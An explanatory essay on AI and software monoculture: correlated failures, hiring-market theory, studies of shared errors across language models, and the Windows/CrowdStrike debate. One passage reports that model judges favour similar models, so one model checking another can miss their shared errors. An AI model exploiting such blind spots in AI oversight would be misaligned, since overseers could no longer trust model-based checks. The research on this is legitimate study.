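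Government buying has a larger effect on when people adopt models and on which developers get a chance. A single agreement makes a product available to millions of officials in the same month, whereas private companies make thousands of separate decisions. A promising developer that lacks an approval or spare cash misses that moment, and must then overcome the agencies' switching costs. The choice narrows most in secret systems, where few cloud services qualify and the department can exclude a supplier by order. Before the dispute, press reports described Claude as the only leading model in use on the military's classified networks.

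Government purchasing could also widen the choice of models. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Pentagon required that at least two factories be able to make critical electronic parts, according to *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), an opinion post that proposes a similar rule for AI. Agencies would buy several models, with the strictest requirements for the most sensitive uses. Adding a second supplier would cost money in approvals, testing and training, and two models trained on similar data might still make the same mistakes. But a second supplier would give an agency a working alternative if a dispute, a court order or a technical fault took the first model away.

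## Why would it matter if many institutions used the same model?

Institutions that rely on the same model fail at the same time or on the same people, though not necessarily more often. This does extra harm when losses grow faster than the number of failures, or when someone who gets a wrong decision from one institution could otherwise have got a right one from another. Most of the theory concerns hiring, where a shared algorithm can lower the quality of new employees but also get more of them their first-choice job.

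### One hundred hospitals

Suppose 100 hospitals each rely on an AI model that fails on 1% of days. If they use separate models that fail independently, an average of one hospital a day is affected. If they all use the same model, the average is still one a day, but all 100 are affected at once, on one day in a hundred.

When harm is proportional to the number of failures, N, the two arrangements are equally bad. But neighbouring hospitals may be able to absorb the patients of one failed hospital and not of ten. Suppose, then, that harm grows with N², so that ten simultaneous failures do 100 times the harm of one. The average of N² is its variance plus the square of its mean:

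Independent failures: (100 × 0.01 × 0.99) + 1² = 1.99

Shared failures: 0.01 × 100² = 100

The shared model causes about fifty times as much expected harm as models that fail independently. Different but similar models fall in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two hospitals' failures, expected harm is 1 + 0.99 × (1 + 99ρ). A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 11.8, about six times the figure for independent failures.

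A shared model could make up for this by being more reliable, but to bring expected harm back down to 1.99, it could fail only about once every 14 years instead of once every 100 days.

Correlation can also reduce harm. Suppose every day with a failure requires one expensive emergency repair, however many hospitals are down. Separate models would then need a repair on 63% of days, and the shared model on only 1%. Correlated failure is worse than scattered failure only when harm rises faster than the number of failures.

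### Two employers and one algorithm

A shared algorithm can do harm even if it never breaks down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two employers that each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same true value to both employers, but neither can observe it. Each employer ranks the candidates either with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that both can buy. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but it gives both employers the same ranking, whereas their recruiters judge independently. The employers hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available, and candidates accept any offer.

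Suppose there are three candidates, worth $20,000, $10,000 and nothing a year to an employer after wages. Recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan use several formulas for ranking errors, including the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Under that model, an employer's average gain is as follows.

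| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses recruiters | $12,415 | $12,288 |
| Employer uses the algorithm | $12,766 | $12,358 |

Each employer gains more with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then gains $12,358, which is $57 less than if neither had bought it.

The loss comes from the second hire. The algorithm raises the average value of the first hire from $14,286 to $14,716. But the employer that hires second gets no new information from a ranking its rival has already used, so it takes the next candidate on the list, who is worth $10,000 on average. Its own recruiters would have judged the remaining candidates independently and sometimes found that the rival had passed over the best one, so their hire would have been worth $10,544 on average. The employers therefore lose $544 on the second hire and gain only $430 on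 the first.

The general proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice, which makes an independent ranking valuable. An employer that hires second must also do better when its rival ranks less accurately, because the rival then leaves better candidates available.

Suppose the algorithm improves until an employer whose rival already uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiters. By the second condition, those recruiters would achieve more against a rival that also used recruiters, so both employers would be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves slightly more, each employer strictly prefers it, but both still do worse than if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes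 everyone's journey slower.

The effect is usually small, and it depends on the algorithm being only slightly better than people. In the example above, both employers lose only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Only one employer would buy a less accurate algorithm, and both would gain from sharing a more accurate one. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples the loss is about 4%, and in another, with three employers, the fall is from 0.552 to 0.551. Under a different standard formula for ranking errors, sharing has no effect of its own. They also found a case with fifteen candidates in which an employer does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

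Later work has put a limit on the possible damage. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, report a proof that employers who choose freely among shared and independent methods together get at least half the best achievable total value. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a bound for a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. A guarantee that still allows half the value to be lost is not very reassuring by itself, so the small losses in worked examples are a better reason not to worry. Such ratios also stop making sense if some employees cost more than they produce, because sharing a method can then turn an overall gain into an overall loss, as Kleinberg and Raghavan show.

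### A market with many employers

The theory with only two employers explains little about applicants, who take whatever they are offered. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models many employers and lets applicants choose among offers. All employers want the applicants with the highest true value, but they see only estimates, which equal the true value plus a random error. Employers that share an algorithm all use the same estimate of each applicant, while employers that evaluate separately each make their own estimate with its own error. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and applicants' preferences among employers vary at random.

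The market settles into a stable matching, in which no employer and applicant would both prefer each other to their current matches. This means every employer makes an offer to anyone whose estimate is above a common cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. An applicant needs only one estimate above the cutoff to get a job.

When employers evaluate applicants separately, a strong applicant has many chances to be recognised. Weak applicants have just as many chances to get lucky, but the cutoff rises to keep the number of accepted offers equal to the number of jobs. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of employers grows, the market ends up hiring only the best applicants, even if each employer's judgement is poor. This result holds only if very large errors are rare enough. Hedden and Raghavan describe later work by Peng and Garg in which hiring approaches a lottery when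 such errors are common. A shared algorithm makes the same number of mistakes however many employers use it.

In this example, 25 employers together have jobs for half of all applicants. Applicants' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the errors in estimating them are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. Peng and Garg's formulas then give the following chances.

| Applicant | Outcome | Shared algorithm | Separate evaluation |
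|---|---|---|---|
| Better than 70% of the others | Gets a job | 70% | Over 99% |
| Better than 70% of the others | Gets first-choice job | 70% | 24% |
| Better than 30% of the others | Gets a job | 30% | 0% |

A cautious person in the top half would probably prefer separate evaluation, because it nearly guarantees a job. Someone who cares mainly about working for a particular employer might prefer the shared algorithm.

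Applicants as a group do better with the shared algorithm. The same number get jobs either way, because the number of jobs is fixed. But with a shared algorithm, an applicant who is good enough for one employer is good enough for all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. With separate evaluation, only about 29% of those hired get their first choice in this example. Employers do worse with the shared algorithm because they hire weaker people.

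A shared algorithm helps applicants less if they all want to work for the same employer, since few of them can. But in simulations with correlated preferences, Peng and Garg still found that applicants did better when employers shared an algorithm, and that employers did better when they evaluated applicants separately.

When institutions evaluate applicants separately, people who apply to more places also have an advantage, because each application brings another estimate of the applicant. Under a shared algorithm, extra applications don't improve anyone's chance of a job. The difference matters for fairness in American college admissions. Peng and Garg cite data showing that students who sent at least 15 applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

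### Rejected everywhere

These averages don't show when every employer rejects the same person. An employer might reject good candidates for a silly reason, such as a two-column résumé. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that such arbitrariness is not normally a moral problem. It becomes one when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same silly reason can then exclude a person from a wide range of opportunities. Researchers call this systemic exclusion. Hedden and Raghavan describe the case of Kyle Behm, an American job applicant who was rejected repeatedly and eventually learned that the employers all used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

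Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a measure of outcome homogenization. They take the share of people whom every system fails and divide it by the share that chance alone would produce:

H = (share failed by all systems) / (product of the systems' failure rates).

If three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable borrowers and their errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of reliable borrowers are refused by all three. H is the actual share refused by all three divided by this expected share. If the banks share a model, they all refuse the same 10%, and H is 100. If the actual share is 2%, H is 20. An H of 1 means the overlap is no greater than chance.

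Ordinary accuracy tests can miss overlap in different systems' errors. In Bommasani and colleagues' experiment with German credit records, sharing training data increased the overlap but hardly changed the systems' error rates. Checks for discrimination can miss it too. In an experiment with US census data, the overlap was clear among individuals but close to chance when the researchers compared racial groups.

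### Which objections survive?

Hedden and Raghavan find most objections to monoculture weaker than its critics suppose. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 proof about the two employers, so this is partly a reassessment by one of the field's founders. They study a market in which algorithms make the whole hiring decision, reasoning that if such an extreme monoculture is fairly harmless, milder ones should be too.

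Their main reply to the exclusion objection is that the number of jobs doesn't depend on who picks the candidates. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without, whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Someone rejected by one employer can still be hired by another that uses the same ranking, because the first employer's runner-up is the next employer's top choice. Bommasani and colleagues had conceded part of this, noting that some people must be rejected everywhere when jobs are scarce.

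A critic could answer that a single algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole ethnic group, since it takes only one biased ranking instead of ninety. Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate algorithms can shut a group out without ranking it last. Someone whom all ninety employers rank second can still be left without a job if each employer has a different favourite. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a group, while separate algorithms might not. If none is that biased, monoculture can't exclude a whole group of ten, but separate algorithms could by bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan see no clear reason to think either case is more realistic, and add that discrimination is easier to find in one algorithm than in the interaction of many.

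Creel has also argued that people whom a shared algorithm screens out could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative, such as some random selection, would let more applicants have their applications read by a human. Hedden and Raghavan reply that having a human read an application is worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job. They also doubt that fairness requires giving everyone a chance when some candidates are better qualified. They answer the fear that the same people would be jobless year after year by noting that any decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent work. Separate algorithms that judged people more accurately might even pick the same applicants more consistently.

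The argument about fixed numbers is convincing for jobs, and roughly so for college places and loans, but not for decisions that aren't rationed. Suppose three hospitals check a patient's scan for cancer, each using a model that misses 10% of tumours. All three miss one tumour in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they share a model, and no other patient gains from the mistake. The same applies to wrongful fraud alerts. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work, so the exclusion objection remains strong there. Even in hiring, Peng and Garg's results show that a shared algorithm leaves more strong candidates without jobs, although the total number of people hired is unchanged.

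Objections about people's control over their own lives apply both to using a single algorithm and to using many. A single algorithm gives applicants one target to game, so a trick that raises their score without making them better candidates becomes more useful. Using many algorithms favours people with the time and money to prepare for several tests or send dozens of applications.

Hedden and Raghavan take the objections about information more seriously. Separate judgements contain more information than one judgement, as both hiring theories show. They offer three replies:

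- Human recruiters and rival algorithms already share many errors, so real diversity helps less than the theories assume.
- An employer that finds good candidates whom the common algorithm overlooks can profit by hiring them.
- One algorithm can combine the scores of many.

In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged the estimates of all the separate algorithms chose the best employees. Separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. But someone would first have to build and pay for all the separate algorithms, which Hedden and Raghavan admit may be impractical. Competing model developers would also have little reason to hand over their systems.

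The objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that it can hinder learning over time. Suppose a new treatment is better than the old one, but the first few patients do badly. A shared system that always recommends whatever has worked best so far may drop the treatment everywhere, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If ten separate systems each had an independent 20% chance of dropping it, the chance that all ten would do so would be about one in ten million. Hedden and Raghavan prove that when people always choose the option that looks best, a society that pools all its information is more likely to misidentify the better of two options in the long run than one with several separate pools.

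The damage is limited in hiring because employers can't all hire the top candidate, so some must try others. But in simulations of 100 workers over 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms still outperformed an ordinary shared one. A shared algorithm that began with everyone's information did better still. Real platforms also experiment deliberately, and users with unusual tastes try things that the algorithm wouldn't recommend. The objection is therefore strongest against a shared system that never experiments and whose users nearly always follow its recommendations.

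None of these replies addresses sudden faults. A hiring algorithm that combines a hundred opinions can still fail for every employer using it at once, and the calculation for the hundred hospitals fully applies to it.

### Can developers correct shared errors?

If monoculture is harmful because models err on the same cases, developers could try to train several accurate models that err on different cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how far this is possible when all the models learn from the same data. The paper studies models that give yes-or-no answers and calculates the chance that every model gets a particular case wrong.

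When models are trained on independent datasets, the chance that all of them misjudge the same applicant falls quickly as the number of models grows. If each has a 10% chance of misjudging a given applicant, three models have a 0.1% chance of all doing so. If the models share training data, that chance depends on why they fail.

Sometimes the data lack the necessary information. Suppose that one person in 1,000 belongs to a group of qualified applicants with an unusual career path, and a dataset contains 1,000 people chosen at random. The chance that it includes nobody from the group is

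(1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 37%.

If the dataset has no records from the group, every model trained on it may reject people from the group, and training more models on the same records won't help. Reducing the chance of a missing group to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of a shared error on a particular case to γ requires multiplying the usual amount of data by a factor that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ). They warn that running several models "provides false security" unless the models are trained on independent data.

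In this example, each tenfold reduction in risk takes only another 2,300 records. But new records that include the missing people are hard to find, and a second supplier may not have any if it trained its model on the same websites as the first.

In other cases the data are good enough, but the model fails because of chance events in training, such as the random numbers that set its initial weights. Training it again with different random numbers can then produce a model that gets the case right. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works if, for any fixed set of random numbers, the training method would usually give the same answer about a case even if it had learned from a different sample. Let q be the chance that one model gets the case wrong, ρ the chance that two samples lead to different answers, and k the number of models. With probability at least 1 − √ρ, the data are such that the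 chance of all k models failing is no more than

(2q + √ρ)^k.

If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, three models all fail together at most 0.8% of the time, and this holds for at least 90% of possible datasets. But making a training method that stable takes a lot of data. A developer who only wants to avoid shared errors would usually do better to divide the data among the models, even though each one then learns from fewer examples.

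A shared foundation model gives institutions another source of errors in common. Suppose that, on a certain case, half of all possible foundation models would never lead to an error and the other half would lead to one 20% of the time. Three companies that each adapt a different foundation model, drawn at random, would all fail 0.1% of the time. If they adapted the same one, they would all fail 0.4% of the time, although each company's own error rate would still be 10%.

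A foundation model can also fill gaps in a company's own data. When Bommasani and colleagues trained image systems only on a small collection of celebrity photographs, those systems failed the same people more often than systems adapted from CLIP did. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much larger training set kept the adapted systems from learning the collection's quirks.

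## How often do today's models make the same mistakes?

AI models from rival companies make the same mistakes much more often than they would if their errors were independent. In several studies, the most accurate models' errors overlap the most. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from similarity between the models and how much from hard questions. Either way, adding providers reduces shared errors by less than one would expect from the number of companies.

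### Commercial systems before chatbots

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looks for people whom every available product fails. It uses an audit that recorded the answers of commercial AI systems from 2020 to 2022 on three tasks: reading the emotion in a face, recognising a spoken command, and deciding whether a review was positive. For each task, the audit compared three rival systems, from sellers such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu, on three or four datasets with known answers.

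On a set of spoken digits, the three systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on about 2.7% of recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. Bommasani and colleagues measure outcome homogenization as the ratio of the actual rate to the expected one, which is nearly 5 here. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance. The ratios for the other ten datasets range from 3 to more than 200, and are highest where the systems rarely failed.

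Improvements to the systems did little to help people whom every system had misjudged. Of the errors that a company could have corrected from one year to the next, 27% were on cases that both rivals also got wrong, but these cases made up only 10% of the errors it did correct. For example, all 303 errors that Amazon's system corrected on one set of reviews were on reviews that at least one rival had already judged correctly.

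Toups and colleagues found that board-certified dermatologists also tended to succeed and fail on the same skin images, even more than AI models did. But the models' results matched each other more closely for darker skin, while the dermatologists' results matched about equally for all skin tones.

Some cases are harder than others, and that alone makes models fail on the same ones. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for this in their main analysis, because a case that is hard for a machine may be easy for a person. For example, they had no trouble labelling a sample of the faces that all three systems got wrong.

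### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It left out questions that either model got right because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right, which is no cause for concern.

Two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong will sometimes pick the same wrong answer by chance. If each picked a wrong answer at random, they would agree 1/3 of the time on questions with four options and 1/9 of the time on questions with ten. Kim and colleagues compared these rates with the results on two public leaderboards.

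| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Chance agreement | Average agreement when both err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Nearly every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points, whereas a one-standard-deviation increase in both models' accuracy added about 13. On Hugging Face, which lists open-weight models, having the same developer added 7 points and having the same underlying architecture added 8, both more than the 5 points added by the same increase in accuracy.

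Buyers can't always tell which models are related. A Google model and one from the smaller company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

#### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 employers used one model, 75% would get none. When each employer used a model drawn at random from the 20 models, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion a single model would cause, but left far more than independent rankings would.

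Random ranking is a poor goal for an employer, and some of the excluded applicants may have suited none of the jobs. In a second simulation, each employer hired one person. Employers hired the best people, as judged by human ratings, when they used the newest model from each of the five companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random mix of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Applicants got jobs they preferred when every employer used the same model, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts. The simulation was small, and its human ratings covered only 450 pairs of résumés and jobs.

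### Similarity and capability

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that also uses correct answers. Their score is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right 81% of the time and pick the same wrong answer another 0.3% of the time, so they would agree on 81.3% of questions by chance. κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning complete agreement. If the two models actually agree on 90% of questions, κ is about 0.46. The full version of κ also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a confident mistake from a near tie.

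Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. They found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend.

Similar errors are a particular problem when one model grades another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked 71% of a much smaller Alibaba model's answers as correct, and 67% of a Meta model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Alibaba model had scored 41% and the Meta model 51%. A hospital that checks one company's model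 with another's may therefore miss errors that both models make.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Whether models make the same mistakes more often than chance depends on what the researcher counts as chance. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show that the estimated shared error can nearly disappear when that choice changes. Their criticism is more credible because Garg also worked on the study of the two leaderboards.

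To illustrate the problem, suppose two models from different companies answer 100 questions, half easy and half hard. Their errors are independent among questions of equal difficulty.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 49% | 25% |

A researcher who knows only that two models each fail on 40% of questions would expect both to fail on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. They actually fail together on 25%, which looks like monoculture. But once the researcher accounts for question difficulty, the expected figure is also 25%. If the models had failed together on 23%, the overlap would have been 7 points above the first baseline and 2 points below the second.

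Tempting wrong answers have the same effect. Suppose one wrong option attracts 76% of all mistakes and the other two attract 12% each. Two independent models would then agree on

0.76² + 0.12² + 0.12² ≈ 61%

of their shared errors, about the rate that Kim and colleagues found on HELM. Their baseline of one third is right only if all the wrong options are equally tempting, and people who write exams usually try to include a tempting one.

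#### Testing the leaderboards again

Jo and colleagues went back to the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In this method, the chance of a correct answer is

Φ(aθ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method could also allow for tempting mistakes. With d fixed at the same value for every item, the models' errors were strongly correlated. When d could vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

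This result also depends on which models the researcher includes. Suppose five models from one company all fail on the same 30 of 100 questions. A researcher who tests only those five will conclude that the 30 questions are hard. If ten models from other companies then answer most of the 30 correctly, the five models appear to share a flaw. Monoculture is therefore hardest to measure when nearly all models share the same flaws. When Jo and colleagues analysed real data from OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost independent of one another, but correlations appeared as the researchers added other companies' models.

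Jo and colleagues conclude that the HELM data can't be used to determine why its models make the same mistakes. Some questions may be hard for all of them, or the models may be so alike that what they share can't be detected in the data. The Hugging Face data covered more varied models but still showed some monoculture. Those models formed two groups, which matched the models' origins better than any difference in subject knowledge.

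Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so making the baseline more detailed doesn't solve the problem. They recommend choosing the baseline for theoretical reasons, testing several reasonable ones, using varied models and questions, and explaining any conflict between the results.

Other work has begun to use such baselines. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses all the other models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide, and treats that rate as the chance level for the pair being tested. This accounts for tempting wrong answers, but it hides any flaw the pair shares with the other models. Raw correlations need particular caution because they could partly reflect which tasks are hard. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026)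 reports an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks for one group of models, before any adjustment for difficulty.

### Open-ended writing

Most people use language models for requests with no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 such requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered every request 50 times. Software then turned each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and scored how close any two lists were.

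Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity score between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Some wording matched exactly, as when models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in describing a range of phone cases. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

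Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too weak a baseline, because two answers about time will resemble each other more than an answer about time resembles one about oxygen. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity score was still 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the apparent sameness came from answering the same request. But some repetition remained, since pairs of answers from one model to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs.

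Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from three companies for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. Comparing time to a river has been popular since ancient Greece, so without human answers to the same request, it is unclear whether the models are more repetitive than people.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in five countries which of several answers to everyday requests they preferred. The answers were written to reflect different values. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. The study shows whose preferences the models miss, but it can't show that people would write more varied answers, because people chose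 from answers that were varied by design while the models wrote their own.

Zhang and colleagues asked a single model for four answers that represented diverse values. Other models learned a wider range of preferences from training on the resulting choices than from training on ordinary answers from 21 models. The single model could evidently produce the other views but did not offer them by default, so changing a model's instructions can reduce this kind of sameness more than adding twenty providers.

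### Forecasts

Forecasting tests whether models misjudge the same future events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The error was the model's probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors from the three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

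If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts helps as much as having

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, this gives about 1.2, slightly below Spiro's own figure of 1.3.

However, surprising events produce correlated errors even among sensible forecasters. Suppose each event has a 30% chance of happening, and two people independently give forecasts that vary around 30% by about ten points. When an event happens, both are about 70 points too low, and when it doesn't, both are about 30 points too high. Their errors correlate at about 0.95, although neither has copied the other and both are well calibrated. Spiro compares the models with human correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but these come from earlier research. Without individual human forecasts for the same 568 questions, it is hard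 to say how much of the models' 0.77 correlation comes from their similarity.

Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had adopted the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus crowd's forecast just before that month with its forecast from February 2023 or soon after. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, but nearly all of that shift was explained by its move towards the truth. The rest of the shift was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

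This is weak evidence that errors did not spread. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Also, none of the three models had been released by February 2023, so the test could detect only the influence of older systems with similar biases, a few months after most people first heard of those systems.

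Before ChatGPT, the crowd already tended to overestimate the likelihood of events in the same subject areas as the models. The correlation was 0.87, but across only five areas. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, a new company that trains on the same writing may reproduce them without copying any competitor.

### The newest models

Studies from 2026 tested newer models and mostly found the same overlap in errors between companies' models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had leading models judge which of two answers was better on the RewardBench test. The average error correlation was 0.42 for judges from different providers and 0.40 for judges within Google's Gemini family, so switching provider did not make the judges measurably more independent. By the formula above, the six leading judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.44,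 were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges.

A leading judge and an open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. But the open-weight judges were less accurate, and the experiment doesn't show why the leading ones resembled one another. On a second test, on safety, the Gemini judges were hardly more alike than the open-weight ones, while the GPT, Claude and Grok judges were still considerably more alike. A buyer can't assume that a correlation measured on one task will hold on another.

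Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all of them failed on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in another, about 3% of each. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted far fewer shared failures. The gap remained when the comparison used only one model per provider. These counts are small, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 6%, and a few errors in the answer keys would noticeably change the measured rate.

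### What more providers would change

Market shares can greatly overstate the diversity that new providers bring. If a market goes from five equal providers to ten, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index falls by half, from 0.20 to 0.10. But if every pair of models has an error correlation of 0.42, the number of effectively independent judges rises only from 1.9 to 2.1. Even an unlimited number of providers would not raise it above 2.4. The 0.42 correlation comes from one judging task, and it could be much higher or lower elsewhere.

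The baseline problem matters less for this calculation than for a claim about what causes shared errors. If today's models fail together because some cases are hard, the next model will probably fail on those cases too, and if the cause is similar training data, a new company that uses similar data won't help. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. A developer with different data could correct errors caused by a gap in the other models' training data, but might make no difference where a scan is too blurred for anyone to read.

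How much more providers would help depends on the kind of failure.

| What the systems share | Would more providers reduce joint failures? |
|---|---|
| One company's service, updates or usage rules | Yes, provided customers spread out and the new service doesn't depend on the old one |
| The quirks of one company's family of models | Somewhat, though the newest results show little gain |
| One open-weight model sold under several brands | Only if a new provider trains a different model |
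| Similar training data and methods | Very little, unless the newcomer trains differently |
| Cases that are hard for all current models | Very little |

A compute rule that drove out one of five similar developers would therefore reduce the diversity of errors by less than the developer's market share suggests. That developer's customers would still lose a service that might have kept running when another company's failed. Driving out an unusual developer could do more damage than its share suggests, because a small company that trains on hospital records instead of the public web might have the only model that catches a mistake all the large companies' models make.

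Regulators could easily check for such cases, because benchmarks usually test many models on the same questions. Kim and colleagues urge the organisations that run leaderboards to track error correlations as well as accuracy. They also note that New York City already requires audits of hiring algorithms, but researchers have done little to study overlap between the algorithms that different employers use.

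## What do Windows and the CrowdStrike outage teach about software monoculture?

When many organisations run the same software, one flaw can stop all of them at once. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Security experts have argued since 2003 about whether a mix of products would be safer. A mix limits how far one failure can spread, but it costs more and gives attackers more flaws to try.

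### The 2003 warning about Windows

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that Microsoft's dominance had become a danger to national security. They cited one estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and another that put its market share above 97%. They were most worried about cascade failure, in which each computer that an attack takes over goes on to attack others. Spare computers protect an organisation against random breakdowns, but only spares of a different kind would keep working through such an attack, because identical ones share the flaw it exploits.

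Their evidence came from worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Two of them, Nimda and Slammer, had recently attacked millions of Windows machines. Nimda could get in through any of five flaws. Slammer used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, but many users had not installed the fix. Slammer is therefore also evidence that prompt updates can stop a worm without a change of operating system.

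Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, gave two reasons why popular software suffers more from worms. Attackers prefer common targets, and a worm spreads faster when most of the computers it tries are vulnerable. Suppose each infected computer tries to infect ten others before someone cleans it up. If 95% of computers are vulnerable, each infection leads to an average of 9.5 more and the worm spreads explosively. If only 5% are vulnerable, each infection leads to 0.5 more and the worm dies out.

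Geer and colleagues wanted governments to ensure that no operating system ran on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the technical details that competing products needed to work with Windows, and to offer Office on other systems such as Linux. They saw little point in splitting the company, since that would create two monopolies instead of one.

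The 50% limit would have helped less than they claimed. In the example above, each infection would still lead to five more, so the worm would reach most of the vulnerable half. The other half would keep running, but the vulnerable share would have to be below 10% to stop the worm.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" also estimated that Microsoft's operating systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing ones. The argument was weak because the paper did not count flaws. It took estimates that Microsoft's code was four to six times as long, squared that ratio, and assumed that flaws would rise in proportion to the result.

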